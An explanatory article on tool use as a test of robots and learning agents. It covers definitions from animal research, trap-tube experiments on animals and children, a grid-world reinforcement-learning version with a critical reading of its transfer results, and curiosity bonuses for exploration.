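# Tool use as a test for robots and simulated agents

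## What counts as tool use, and how it is set as a task for a learning agent

Tool use means controlling one object to change another. Animal behaviour researchers have argued over the concept for a century, and roboticists now use it to test what a machine has learned about physical objects.

Suppose a cube lies just beyond a robot arm's reach, and a stick with a hook at one end lies beside the arm. The arm grips the stick, lowers the hook behind the cube and drags the cube in. The arm is the *agent*, the body in control. The stick is the *tool*, the object the agent controls, and the cube is the *target*, the object that has to change. The hook is the stick's *functional region*, the part that touches the target and acts on it.

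Engineers have built this case with physical robots and in simulation. In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), a Panda arm (a common research robot) that can already pull a toy puck with a toy hockey stick has to find a replacement for the stick among crowbars, canes, a selfie stick and a curtain hanger. ManiSkill, a library of simulated robot tasks, includes a similar task. Its *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pull_cube_tool* specifies an L-shaped tool with a 20-centimetre handle and a 5-centimetre hook, and a cube 4 centimetres across. *TOOLDEX* (Elmoghany, Li and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of people using household objects as tools, adds a fourth role for *support objects*, such as plates and worktops, which constrain what happens although nobody moves them directly.

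In much writing on AI, "tool use" means calling software, not moving a physical object such as a stick. For example, *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives robots more than 100 "tools", each a program or model that the robot's controller can call.

### Two definitions from animal research

The most influential definition of tool use comes from Benjamin Beck's 1980 book on animal tool behaviour. For Beck, an animal uses a tool when it employs an "unattached environmental object" to bring about a change more efficiently. What changes may be the "form, position, or condition" of the user, of a different organism or of a second object. The user must hold or carry the tool during use or just before it, and must be "responsible for the proper and effective orientation of the tool".

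Each clause of the definition excludes certain cases. "Unattached" excludes a vine that a monkey hauls up to reach the fruit growing on its end. The clause about holding and carrying excludes fixed surfaces, such as a tree that an animal smashes a fruit against, because the animal carries only the fruit. The requirement that the user be responsible for the tool's orientation excludes accidents, such as when a monkey fleeing through the canopy knocks down branches that happen to deter its pursuers.

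Beck also excluded the rat that presses a lever for food, and his readers disagree about why. St. Amant and Horton (2007), in *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, attribute this to the lever being part of the apparatus. Qin, Brawer and Scassellati (2023), in *Robot tool use*, think Beck required the animal to understand how the tool connects with the goal, which a conditioned lever press does not require. The difference matters for machines because anyone can see whether a lever is attached to the apparatus, but it takes experiments to find out whether a trained robot has understood the connection or only acquired a habit that works.

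The computer scientists St. Amant and Horton made two main criticisms of Beck's definition of tool use. The first is that it excludes attached objects. Suppose a string with a hook on its free end is tied to the rim of a tube, and a bird swings the hook to catch the handle of a bucket of food. Beck's definition excludes this because the string is tied on, but it would count a loose hook used the same way. St. Amant and Horton argue that what matters is how freely the animal can move the object. Their second criticism is that the word "condition" is far too broad. A chimpanzee that puts on a lost hat has changed its own condition, because it is now wearing a hat, but few people would call the hat a tool.

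Their replacement, published in *Animal Behaviour* in 2008, defines tool use as "the exertion of control over a freely manipulable external object" with either of two goals. The first is to alter the physical properties of a target "via a dynamic mechanical interaction". The second is "mediating the flow of information" between the user and its surroundings or other organisms.

"Dynamic" excludes the most cases, including the hat, helmets, nests, a hermit crab's borrowed shell and anything else that works by staying put. Under the "goal" requirement, a wasp that pounds soil flat with a pebble is using a tool, but a chimpanzee that flattens the soil by accident while pounding a nut on the ground is not. The requirement also allows for failed attempts, such as a vulture dropping a stone at an egg and missing. The clause about information admits a gorilla testing the depth of a pool with a stick.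 The gorilla changes nothing in the pool, so this is not tool use in the narrower sense of controlling one object to change another.

The new wording is also unclear in places. In the body of their preprint, St. Amant and Horton classify a bird pulling up a string with food on the end as not using a tool, but in the appendix they count the same test case as tool use. In a 2012 post on Oxford University Press's blog, St. Amant conceded that some of the terms are hard to define and asked whether wasps have "goals". Beck and two co-authors adopted the point about attachment in 2011, when they revised the old definition to allow a "manipulable attached" object.

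### Hard cases

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, and the seekers learned to move ramps into place and use them to get over walls. The nearest animal case is the chimpanzee that stacks boxes to reach fruit. Beck counted this as tool use, since a single box carried into place and climbed would fit his definition. St. Amant and Horton do not, because they argue that the behaviour splits into stacking and climbing, and neither is tool use by itself. If there is a long delay between the two, the behaviour no longer meets Beck's requirement of holding the tool just before use, though nothing that matters has changed. The target of the tool is also unclear. The boxes do nothing to the fruit, and if the target is the chimpanzee, whose position they change, then animals that build mounds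 to stand on should count too.

That argument is good for defining tool use but weaker when applied to tests. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* also includes a task in which a four-legged robot must place an object as a step to reach a high shelf. The object has to be tall enough for the robot to reach the shelf and narrow enough to fit between two obstacles, so choosing it takes much the same judgement as choosing a stick.

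**A box pushed against a door.** The hiders in the same game barricaded doors with boxes and locked the boxes in place. A locked box blocks the door while sitting still, with nobody holding it, so "dynamic" excludes it. Beck's definition includes it only if "blocked" counts as a new condition of the doorway, which is the same loose reading that made the hat a tool. But hiders score by staying out of sight, and a box in a doorway can also block the view. St. Amant and Horton accept an orangutan hiding behind a broken-off branch as tool use because the branch controls what others can see, but they assume the orangutan is holding the branch.

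A chimpanzee that pounds a nut against a rock fixed in the ground is moving the target, not the rock, so it is not using a tool under either definition. This behaviour is usually called *proto-tool use*. If the chimpanzee instead lays the nut on the rock and strikes it with a stone, the stone is a tool but the rock still is not. *IMBench* (Maurya, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a set of 35 simulated tasks, includes a similar case for robots, in which a thin plate lies too flat to grasp and the robot must first slide it to the table's edge. *IMBench* classifies this task under geometry, not tool use.

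In January 2026 two researchers in Vienna, Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg, reported on Veronika, a pet cow that grips a deck broom in her mouth and scratches herself with it. She did so consistently over 70 trials, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Cow Named Veronika Can Scratch Her Back With a Broom*. She also used the broom's two ends for different purposes. Scientific American notes that, among nonhuman species, researchers had consistently documented such flexibility only in chimpanzees. Both definitions count this as tool use, since both allow the user to be the target. The scheme of three roles fits her case less well, because the agent and the target are the same body.

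Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues had earlier argued for a stricter notion, *tooling*, in *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* (2021). The animal must grasp the object and keep managing its contact with the target, so throwing and dropping don't qualify. Of the 201 varieties of tool use they identified in the standard catalogue, 81 qualified as tooling. Veronika's scratching would qualify too, though according to this theory, tooling directed at one's own body is easier than tooling directed at something else.

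Qin and colleagues took the opposite approach in their definition for robots. The robot must attach or secure the object to the end of its arm and manipulate it purposefully, but the contact may be static, so carrying things in a container counts. They exclude other robots as tools and leave that case to research on teams of robots. The hooked stick meets all of these conditions. Ramps and barricades meet some of them, so results with ramps are evidence about a wider ability than results with sticks.

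### Tools used on tools, and tools made

*Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* (Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes several ways of using more than one tool. It uses *tool set* only for several tools used in turn on the same food, as when a chimpanzee breaks into a termite mound with a stout stick and then fishes with a thin one. In *metatool use*, a tool acts on something other than the final goal. The standard example is using a short stick that cannot reach the food to get a longer stick that can, which the paper calls *sequential* tool use. It calls using one tool to shape another *constructive* tool use.

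St. Amant and Horton treat making a tool as preparation, as when a carpenter wraps sandpaper around a block before sanding. On that view, a robot could be good at using tools but bad at making them, or the reverse, so a test of one skill is weak evidence of the other.

### The task as a decision process

For a learning agent, somebody has to turn all this into a problem with a score. The usual form is a *Markov decision process*, which Wenke, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *Reasoning and Generalization in RL*, write out for a grid-world copy of the trap tube, a puzzle from animal research. It consists of

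- a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$;
- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward $R(s, a)$, a number that the agent receives at each step;
- a distribution from which each attempt, or *episode*, draws its starting state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, and not on how the agent got there.

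In a tool task the state has an inner structure. Following the roles that Elmoghany and colleagues distinguish, it can be written as

$$s_t = (x_t^{\text{agent}},\; x_t^{\text{tool}},\; x_t^{\text{target}},\; x_t^{\text{support}}),$$

where each $x$ holds the position, orientation and other relevant properties of one participant. Elmoghany and colleagues split the action to match. The *agent action* moves the hand or gripper; the *tool action* is the motion of the tool, which acts on the target by contact. So the effect travels along a chain: the gripper moves, the tool moves with it, the tool touches the target, the target changes. As long as the cube is out of reach, the arm can affect it only through that chain.

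The agent acts by a *policy* $\pi$, the learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does. A good policy earns a high expected return,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is here the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In ManiSkill's cube task, the state includes the positions and orientations of the gripper, the tool and the cube. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, and the agent succeeds if the cube ends up within 0.6 metres of the robot's base. The success test checks only that distance, so an arm that somehow dragged the cube in with its bare gripper would also pass.

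ManiSkill offers two kinds of reward for this task, which pose rather different problems. The *sparse reward* comes only when the whole task is complete. The *dense reward* comes in stages, with up to 2 points for bringing the gripper to the handle, 2 for gripping it, up to 1.5 for placing the tool at a set position relative to the cube, and more for progress in pulling. The dense reward therefore already specifies that the stick is for pulling and where the hook should go. An agent that learns from it shows that it can control a hook, without showing that it could have discovered the hook's use.

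Writing the task this way does dispose of St. Amant's question about the wasp. A simulated agent's assigned goal is a line of code.

### How agents learn

In *reinforcement learning*, the agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. It needs no examples of tool use, but it must sometimes succeed by chance, which can take a very long time when rewards are sparse.

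*Imitation learning* starts from demonstrations, each a record of observations $o$, actions $a$ and often an instruction $\ell$. Training adjusts the policy to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, which *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026) expresses as maximising the average of $\log \pi(a \mid o, \ell)$ over the data. The method's strength is that the learner doesn't have to discover the hook trick, because the demonstrator supplies it. For the same reason, a learner that succeeds may only be copying the demonstrations well.

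A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. It can write "use the hook to pull the cube", but it can't carry out the action. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes images and an instruction and produces robot actions. *Look Before Acting* (2026) describes the typical VLA as an image encoder, a large language model, and a decoder that turns the language model's output into movements. Developers usually train VLAs by imitation.

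Maurya and colleagues compared describing how to do a task with actually doing it. On their two tasks involving tools or extended reach, GPT-5.5, a vision-language model (VLM), identified the physical constraints about 91% of the time and proposed a correct plan about 76% of the time. It never succeeded when it had to carry out the tool task by choosing from a menu of preset movements, with new camera images after each movement. Giving it the exact positions of the objects did not help.

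### Why simulate

A *physics simulator* is a program that computes, in small time steps, how bodies move under forces and contacts. *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (2026) lists the main ones in robot learning: MuJoCo, a fast engine with stable contact behaviour; Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, which run on graphics processors; and Genesis, a newer platform that combines several kinds of physics.

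Repetition is cheap in a simulator. Baker and colleagues needed 132.3 million episodes of hide-and-seek before the hiders learned to lock the ramps away, and got through them in 34 hours, or roughly a thousand episodes a second. At twenty seconds an attempt, a single real robot would need more than eighty years. (The saving shrinks when the agent itself is expensive to run. Maurya and colleagues put one full round of their execution test, on 16 tasks, at about $1,800, and so tried only one VLM.)

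A simulator also gives the experimenter exact control over what changes. Wenke and colleagues can change a tool's colour without changing its shape or position, or do the reverse, to find out which change makes the policy fail. Seeded resets, in which a stored number fixes the random layout, let experimenters test two policies on exactly the same scene. An untrained policy can also slam a hook into the table without damaging any equipment.

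A tool has its effect through contact, but contact is hard to simulate well. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) reports that precision tasks in Isaac are sensitive to the physics solver's settings.

### Affordances and recombination

An *affordance* is something that an object lets a particular agent do, given the object's properties and the agent's body. For example, a hooked stick lets a robot arm pull things only if the arm can grip and lift the stick. Qin and colleagues treat affordances as relations between actions, objects and effects. Some robots learn these relations from data.

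*Compositional generalisation* is success on a new combination of elements that each appeared in training in other combinations. Elmoghany and colleagues test it by holding back particular triples of tool, action and target. For example, the training data may include spatulas, cutting and dough, but never a spatula cutting dough. Holding back the spatula altogether would instead test whether the policy can handle an unfamiliar tool.

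Wimpenny and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epstein and others trained pigeons, in separate sessions, to push a box to a green spot and to climb a box and peck at a picture-like "banana" key. When the box stood away from the key and there was no green spot, the pigeons pushed the box under the key, climbed up and pecked. Birds that had missed part of the training never solved the problem. Wimpenny and colleagues treat this chaining of separately learned behaviors as the simpler explanation, to be ruled out before crediting an animal with planning. In robot learning, combining separately trained skills in a new situation would already be an achievement.

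## The trap-tube task: three kinds of generalisation in a grid world

The trap tube is a puzzle that animal psychologists use to find out what an animal has learned when it gets food with a stick. The food lies out of reach inside a transparent tube, beside a hole that leads to a small trap. It comes out if the animal pushes the stick in at one end, but drops into the trap if the animal pushes from the other. Wenke and colleagues made a grid-world copy of the task and took three kinds of test for it from the argument over what the animals knew.

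### Monkeys, chimpanzees and an upside-down tube

Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994), in *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys*, tested four capuchins that could already push food out of a plain tube with a stick. Each monkey had 140 attempts at the tube with the trap. Three never did better than chance. The fourth, Rb, improved and succeeded in 95% of its last 60 attempts.

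Further tests showed that Rb was following a rule about distance, inserting the stick at the end farther from the food. When the trap is in the middle of the tube, this always pushes the food out safely, so a monkey can succeed without noticing the trap.

The following year Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995), in *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees*, gave the task to five chimpanzees, and two of them learned it. As a control, the researchers this time moved the trap to one side and put the food in the middle, equally far from both ends, so that the distance rule no longer helped. The two chimpanzees still succeeded. But as a 2020 review, *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, points out, they could also have succeeded by following another simple rule, which is to push the food away from the trap wherever the trap is.

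Turning the tube upside down was meant to test for that rule. The trap is now on top, where food cannot fall into it, so an animal that understands traps has no reason to avoid it. Rb still avoided it, as did chimpanzees that the psychologist Daniel Povinelli tested later. Many researchers concluded that these animals had learned to recognise a trap without understanding what it does.

An animal that understands the trap may still avoid it when it is harmless, because the food comes out either way and the habit works. People do something similar. Silva, Page and Silva (2005), in *Methodological–conceptual problems in the study of chimpanzees' folk physics*, gave trap-tube problems to adult humans, who were biased towards putting the stick in at the far end of the tube when they had no need to.

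A pass is also hard to interpret. In Mulcahy and Call's *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task* (2006), ten apes had a wider tube that let them pull the food towards themselves as well as push it away, and nine preferred to pull. Two orangutans and a chimpanzee learned to avoid the trap, in 44 attempts on average, and all three stopped avoiding it once it was upside down. This looks like understanding, but an animal with a very narrow visual rule would also pass. Seed, Hanus and Call (2011), in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, note that an animal may stop avoiding the trap because the inverted tube no longer looks like the one it learned about.

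### One cue, two opposite answers

A better control penalises the old habit. In *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus* (2006), Amanda Seed, Tebbich, Emery and Clayton gave eight rooks a tube with two traps. The working trap had a black disc sealing its bottom, so any food the bird pulled over it was lost. The other trap was harmless and came in two designs. In design A, it had a black disc at the top, so food slid across. In design B, it had no disc, so food fell through to where the bird could get it.

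Seven of the eight rooks learned to avoid the working trap, taking between 30 and 140 attempts, and those that had learned one design solved the other immediately. A rule such as "avoid the disc at the bottom" would have been enough to pass these tests.

The experimenters then tested the rooks on two new tubes, each containing only the two harmless traps. In design C they plugged both ends, so food could get out only by falling through, and the bird had to pull away from the disc at the top. In design D they lowered the tube onto the shelf, so food that fell through was out of reach, and the bird had to pull towards the disc. A bird that always pulled towards the disc, or always away from it, would therefore pass one test and fail the other. Six of the seven rooks performed at chance on both, and one female solved both. The paper calls this result "suggestive", and allows that she may have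 abstracted a rule without understanding any unseen forces.

Chimpanzees gave much the same result when they did not need a stick. In *Chimpanzees Solve the Trap Problem When the Confound of Tool-Use is Removed* (Seed, Call and colleagues, 2009), eight chimpanzees moved the food with their fingers through slots in the front of a box. All eight learned to avoid the trap, in 40 to 100 attempts, and one passed both transfer tests. The experimenters then built a trap task that differed from the box in size, shape, colour and material, and gave it to 15 chimpanzees, about half of them with a tool and the rest without. The chimpanzees did better if they had used the earlier box and worse if they had to use a tool.

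The second of those effects matters for interpreting all the older failures. *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes* reports that apes using a tool in a maze did worse than apes using their fingers, and suggests that they struggle to track how the tool relates to the food and how the food relates to the surface at the same time. An ape that loses its food to the trap may therefore understand traps but be too occupied with the tool to use that knowledge.

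### Stickers in place of traps

Another control keeps the predictive information but hides the physical mechanism. Seed and Call tested some children on a trap box with a transparent front and others on one with a covered front. Stickers on the covered box marked the positions of the hidden traps and barriers, so a child who attended to the stickers could win every time.

With the transparent box, four of eight children aged two and a half succeeded, as did all eight aged three and a half. All but one of these twelve went on to pass designs C and D. With the covered box, no child of either age succeeded in 40 attempts, and none of eight children aged four and a half succeeded either. Three of eight succeeded at five and a half, and eight of sixteen at six and a half. Two of the children who failed had clearly noticed the stickers, because they nearly always moved the ball towards the one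 that meant "trap". The published version, *Space or physics?* (2014), concludes that children from about two and a half combine physical and spatial information to solve the problem.

Experimenters gave apes a different kind of covered test, using strings. Food lay at the far end of two strings, one of them broken in the middle, and the ape had to pull the unbroken one. In the covered version, a lid hid the middle of both strings, and the experimenters stuck a broken and an unbroken piece of string on top of the lid, directly above the real ones. Eight of the twelve chimpanzees and bonobos solved the open version, but none solved the covered version in 100 attempts.

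If the apes had solved the open version only by learning which picture goes with food, the covered version should have been about as easy, since its picture was similar and predicted the food equally well. Seed and colleagues take the gap in performance as evidence that the apes and young children were using facts about how objects behave. They concede that it is hard to rule out another explanation, that some cues are more noticeable in some settings than in others.

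### Perceptual, structural and symbolic knowledge

These experiments led Seed and colleagues to distinguish three ways in which an animal might represent the same trap.

*Perceptual knowledge* links an object's appearance to the right response. The animal sees the trap as a horizontal line and has learned to move food away from such lines, but it has not learned that the line is solid. It should therefore succeed on new tasks only if they look similar, and it should keep responding to the line even when the line could not stop the food, for instance because it is too small or flimsy.

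*Structural knowledge* includes what an object does, for example that the trap is a solid barrier. A change of colour or texture should make little difference to an animal with this knowledge, but a task that looks familiar and violates the usual physics should confuse it. The animal should also be able to use other senses, so if it learned the task by sight, it could find the barrier by touch in the dark.

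With *symbolic knowledge*, one thing stands for another by an arbitrary link, as when a blue sticker stands for a solid barrier. The child has to ignore what the sticker physically is, a flat piece of plastic that could not stop a ball, in order to use what it represents. Seed and colleagues derive a test from this. Making a cue more eye-catching should help an animal that is learning a perceptual association but hinder symbolic use, because it draws attention to the object itself.

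Seed and colleagues proposed the scheme in response to Povinelli and his colleagues, who had argued that only humans reason about abstract properties they cannot observe, and that other animals rely on appearances. Seed and colleagues replied that "appearances" covers two very different things, and that humans may differ from other animals in their use of symbols. They also said that one animal can use more than one kind of knowledge, and may fall back on a perceptual rule when the task becomes awkward to handle.

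### The tube as a grid

Wenke and colleagues' version is a grid of 12 by 12 cells. Each cell has a colour made of three numbers, so at each step the agent receives 432 numbers describing the whole scene. The food sits in an enclosure with pieces of tube on two opposite sides, a trap on the third side and an exit on the fourth. The agent cannot walk through any of these, but the food can pass through the exit.

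At each step the agent chooses one of four directions to grasp in and one of four to move in, which makes 16 possible actions. If the tool is in the neighbouring cell in the grasping direction, it moves with the agent. Otherwise, grasping has no effect.

In a typical successful episode, the agent walks across the grid until it is next to the tool. If the tool is on its right, the agent grasps right, and the two then move together, one cell at a time, for as long as it keeps grasping on that side. The agent brings the tool up against the food and pushes until the food passes through the exit. Then it lets go and walks to the food, which ends the episode. The reward is sparse, with 1 for reaching the food and 0 if 50 steps run out first.

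In the animal version, a monkey that pushed the wrong way lost its food. Wenke and colleagues describe the trap in their version as a barrier, so a wrong push seems to use up some of the agent's 50 steps but leave it free to try again.

To make new tasks, they apply a *transfer function*, which takes the states of the original task and maps them to altered ones:

$$\mathcal{F}: S \to S'.$$

There are three such functions, and each produces a *transfer set*, a group of test tasks that differ from the original in one specified way.

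- The perceptual transfer, $\mathcal{F}_P$, changes the layout. It draws new positions for the agent, food, trap and exit, a new position and orientation for the tool, and a new size and orientation for the tube.
- The structural transfer, $\mathcal{F}_{St}$, changes the colours of the tool, trap, tube, exit and ground. It leaves the agent and the food as they were.
- The symbolic transfer, $\mathcal{F}_{Sy}$, picks an object from the tool, trap, tube and exit, and swaps its appearance with the tool's. The tool still works as a tool, but it may now look like a piece of tube.

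Combining the functions gives four more sets, for a total of seven. The original task has some chance of appearing in each.

### Five runs on a single layout

Wenke and colleagues trained the agent with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning. One version used PPO alone, and another added a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching situations that the agent predicts badly. Both versions had a recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next.

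In the first experiment, the agents trained only on the original task, for up to 256,000 episodes. The curious agent solved it in all five runs, after about 102,000 episodes on average. The plain agent solved it in none, presumably because it almost never had a success to learn from.

Neither agent could do any of the altered tasks, except where the alteration happened to leave the task exactly as it was.

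Five out of five on the original task is not very impressive, because the task never changes and an agent could solve it every time by repeating a fixed list of moves without observing the grid. The failure on recoloured tasks is informative because recolouring leaves every object where it was, so the same moves would still have worked. The curious agent had found those moves but could not carry them out once the colours changed, which means that it had tied them to colours irrelevant to the solution. This is quite close to what Seed and colleagues mean by perceptual knowledge. It also resembles the behaviour of the pigeons they describe, which had learned to choose an unbroken strip over a broken one and failed when the material changed shape and colour.

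### Training on everything at once

In the second experiment, the agents trained for up to 512,000 episodes on tasks with all three alterations mixed together. Wenke and colleagues then measured the share of tasks solved in each transfer set, averaged over five runs. The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations across the runs.

| What changes in the test tasks | Plain agent | Curious agent |
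|---|---|---|
| Layout (perceptual) | 0% | 2% ± 3% |
| Colours (structural) | 0% | 0% |
| Tool's appearance swapped (symbolic) | 35.5% ± 10.9% | 40.2% ± 16.9% |
| Layout and colours | 0% | 0% |
| Layout and swap | 7% ± 3.6% | 29.7% ± 8.1% |
| Colours and swap | 19.4% ± 3.2% | 33.1% ± 19.7% |
| All three | 4.4% ± 3.2% | 24.4% ± 9% |

These numbers are on the generous side, since they come from the moment in training when the agent's overall test score was highest.

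Taken at face value, the results in the table reverse the expected order of difficulty. The agents did best on the symbolic tasks and had almost no success on the rest. Yet Seed and colleagues regard symbolic knowledge as the most demanding of the three, and children acquire it years after the others.

Part of the explanation is that the symbolic transfer sometimes does nothing. It draws from a list of four objects that includes the tool itself, and swapping the tool with itself changes nothing. If each object is equally likely, a quarter of the "symbolic" tasks are the original task. Write $s$ for the overall success rate, $p$ for the rate when the tool keeps its own appearance and $q$ for the rate when it takes another object's. Then

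$$s = \tfrac{1}{4}p + \tfrac{3}{4}q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{4s - p}{3}.$$

An agent that always solves the original task but fails every task with a swap would score 25%. The original task could therefore account for up to 25 of the curious agent's 40 percentage points, in which case the agent solved only about 20% of the changed tasks. If it never solved the original task, it solved about 54% of the changed ones. The results don't show where the agent falls between these figures, because the agents in this experiment did not train on the original task by itself and have no separate score for it.

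There are also only four tasks here, one for each object on the list, because the layout and the other colours are fixed. A score of 40% means that the average run solved between one and two of them.

The free quarter cannot explain the strangest results in the table, which are the scores on the combined sets. When the colours change and the tool keeps its own look, the curious agent solves 0% of the tasks. Adding the swap raises the score to 33%, although it should make the tasks harder. The unswapped quarter of those tasks differ only in colour, and the agent scores nothing on such tasks, so by the same formula it must solve about 44% of the swapped ones. The same calculation gives about 39% for layout and swap, against 2% for layout alone, and about 33% for all three changes, against 0% for layout and colours. If the draw is not even, the exact figures change, but swapped tasks are still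 easier for the agent than unswapped ones.

So the swap seems to make the task easier, and one reading of its definition would explain why. Wenke and colleagues write that the symbolic transfer swaps the tool's "structural and perceptual properties" with another object's, and elsewhere they use "perceptual" to cover position and shape. If the tool trades places with part of the enclosure, the agent can grab one of the walls around the food, drag it aside and walk in, without pushing the food anywhere. An agent might well find such a shortcut by luck. This would also explain why the plain agent, which never solved the original task in the first experiment, scored 35.5% here, more than the free quarter could account for. Wenke and colleagues do not discuss the pattern, and this explanation is a guess from their wording, but if it is right, the 40% has little to do with symbols.

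In testing, the agent solved none of the tasks that changed the layout and colours without a swap, although about a quarter of its training tasks should have had exactly those changes. That amounts to well over 100,000 practice episodes over the full length of training. The agent failed to learn the task, so this result can't show whether learning would carry over to new cases.

The network may have been part of the problem. It processes small patches of the grid and then pools the results over all positions, which could easily lose information about where things are. Wenke and colleagues suspect that this type of network recognises local objects well but is not enough to handle interactions between separated objects.

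These results are from 2019 and come from small networks trained from scratch. Half a million episodes was not much training even then, and the hide-and-seek agents of Baker and colleagues, from the same year, had about 250 times as many. Wenke and colleagues expected that the same agents might master the tasks "given enough compute". The scores are a baseline for that method and amount of training, not a limit on what a later agent could do.

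### Whether recolouring tests structural knowledge

The results would mean more if each transfer tested the kind of knowledge it is named after. Wenke and colleagues took their definitions almost word for word from Seed and colleagues, and define structural generalisation as success across "stimuli that share abstract, structural features". Changing colours does seem to fit, because Seed and colleagues expect an animal with structural knowledge to still succeed after a change of colour.

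But their reason for expecting it does not hold in the grid. A rook looking at a recoloured tube can still see that one trap has a floor and the other has a hole, because the shape shows what each trap does whatever its colour. The agent in the grid has little besides colour to go on. A green cell looks no more solid than a red one, so once the colours change, the agent cannot see which side is the trap and which is the exit. Wenke and colleagues say the agent may have to find out by trying, and then remember the answer for the rest of the episode.

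That ability is worthwhile, and arguably more useful to a robot than knowing in advance what traps look like. But the task is a test of exploration and memory that a chimpanzee at the trap box did not need to pass. The closest animal experiment is perhaps the covered box, where a newcomer cannot work out the physics from the visible marks. Even there, the stickers kept their meaning from one attempt to the next, whereas the grid's colours change with every episode.

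When only the colours change, an agent can also pass without knowing anything about structure. The objects stay in the same places, so an agent that ignored the picture and replayed the original moves would score 100% on the structural set. Success on this set would therefore show very little unless the layout changed too, although failure does show that the agent depends on colour.

The symbolic transfer has a similar gap. In the test with children, a sticker stands for a barrier behind the cover. The tool in the grid takes on the colours of the tube, but those colours don't represent anything. The agent just has to unlearn an association, because a movable object now looks like an immovable one. Wenke and colleagues also present the stickered box among studies of chimpanzees, monkeys and crows, although that test was given to children, and most of those under six failed it.

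Designs C and D would translate into the grid more faithfully. The colours and shapes would stay as they were in training, but what they imply would change. For example, the enclosure could have two openings that the agent knows well, with a wall outside one in some episodes and outside the other in the rest. The agent would have to push the food towards a familiar object in one task and away from the same object in the other, so it could not solve both by remembering colours or repeating a stored list of moves.

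## How an agent discovers that an object can be used as a tool

In the trap-tube grid, the agent with a curiosity bonus solved the original task in every run, while the plain agent never solved even that task. The task gave neither agent any reward for grasping the tool, carrying it or placing it against the food, so an agent had no evidence that the tool was worth touching until it completed the whole chain of moves by chance.

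### The odds of a lucky success

Suppose a task needs eight correct moves in a row, and the agent picks each move at random from eight options. Its chance of completing the chain is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^8 = \frac{1}{16{,}777{,}216} \approx 0.00000006.$$

The first success takes about 16.8 million attempts on average, and there is a 37% chance of having had none after that many. At twenty seconds an attempt, a real robot would need more than ten years. A simulator that runs a thousand attempts a second would need less than five hours, but about two years if the chain were four moves longer.

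If the agent gets a reward after every correct move and can continue from there, it needs about eight tries for each move, or 64 in total.

Real tasks are usually more forgiving than this example, because several sequences of moves may work and the agent can undo some mistakes. Random exploration can still fail, though. In *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer, 2017), a humanoid robot's arm was placed in front of two joysticks. The left one did nothing, while the right one steered a second robot, which could push a tennis ball around an arena. The ball's motion controlled lights and sounds. The joystick works through electronics, so this is tool use only in a loose sense. Random five-second arm movements reached the left joystick about 10% of the time and the right one almost never.

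The robot then made 5,000 attempts over about ten hours, under several rules for choosing what to practise. One version always tried to move the ball, and it explored no better than random movement because it couldn't reach the joysticks. Other versions set themselves goals for every object in the scene. While trying to move the left joystick, they reached the right one about 5% of the time, and while practising with the right one, they moved the second robot about 15% of the time. Only these versions discovered the lights and sounds.

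One version of the robot's learning method favoured whichever object the robot was currently getting better at controlling, and another picked objects at random. They did about equally well, though there were only three runs of each. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from having goals for the intermediate objects, rather than from how the robot chose among objects. Forestier and colleagues had given the robot a ready-made list of objects to track, but it had to discover which of them were useful for moving others.

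### A bonus for surprise

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version of the curiosity bonus, which the agent receives at each step.

1. The agent observes state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$ and observes the next state $s_{t+1}$.
2. A neural network turns each state into a list of features, $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$.
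3. An *inverse model* guesses the action from the two lists. Training it to guess well also trains the features, so they come to describe things that the agent's actions affect.
4. A *forward model* takes $\phi(s_t)$ and $a_t$ and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$.
5. The agent receives a bonus proportional to the squared error of that prediction, in addition to any reward from the task:

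$$r_t^{\text{bonus}} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the bonus.

If the features are the positions of a stick and a cube in centimetres, and $\eta$ is 0.02, the bonus can be calculated directly. The first time the gripper knocks the stick 10 centimetres, the forward model predicts no movement, so the bonus is $0.01 \times 10^2 = 1$. Once the model's error for such knocks has fallen to 1 centimetre, the bonus is only 0.01, and the agent can earn more by doing something new, such as pushing the stick into the cube. The bonus therefore gives the agent a reason to handle the stick long before using it has earned any reward from the task.

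*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) reports an experiment in a simulated maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the goal. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found the goal, while agents with one typically learned to reach it every time.

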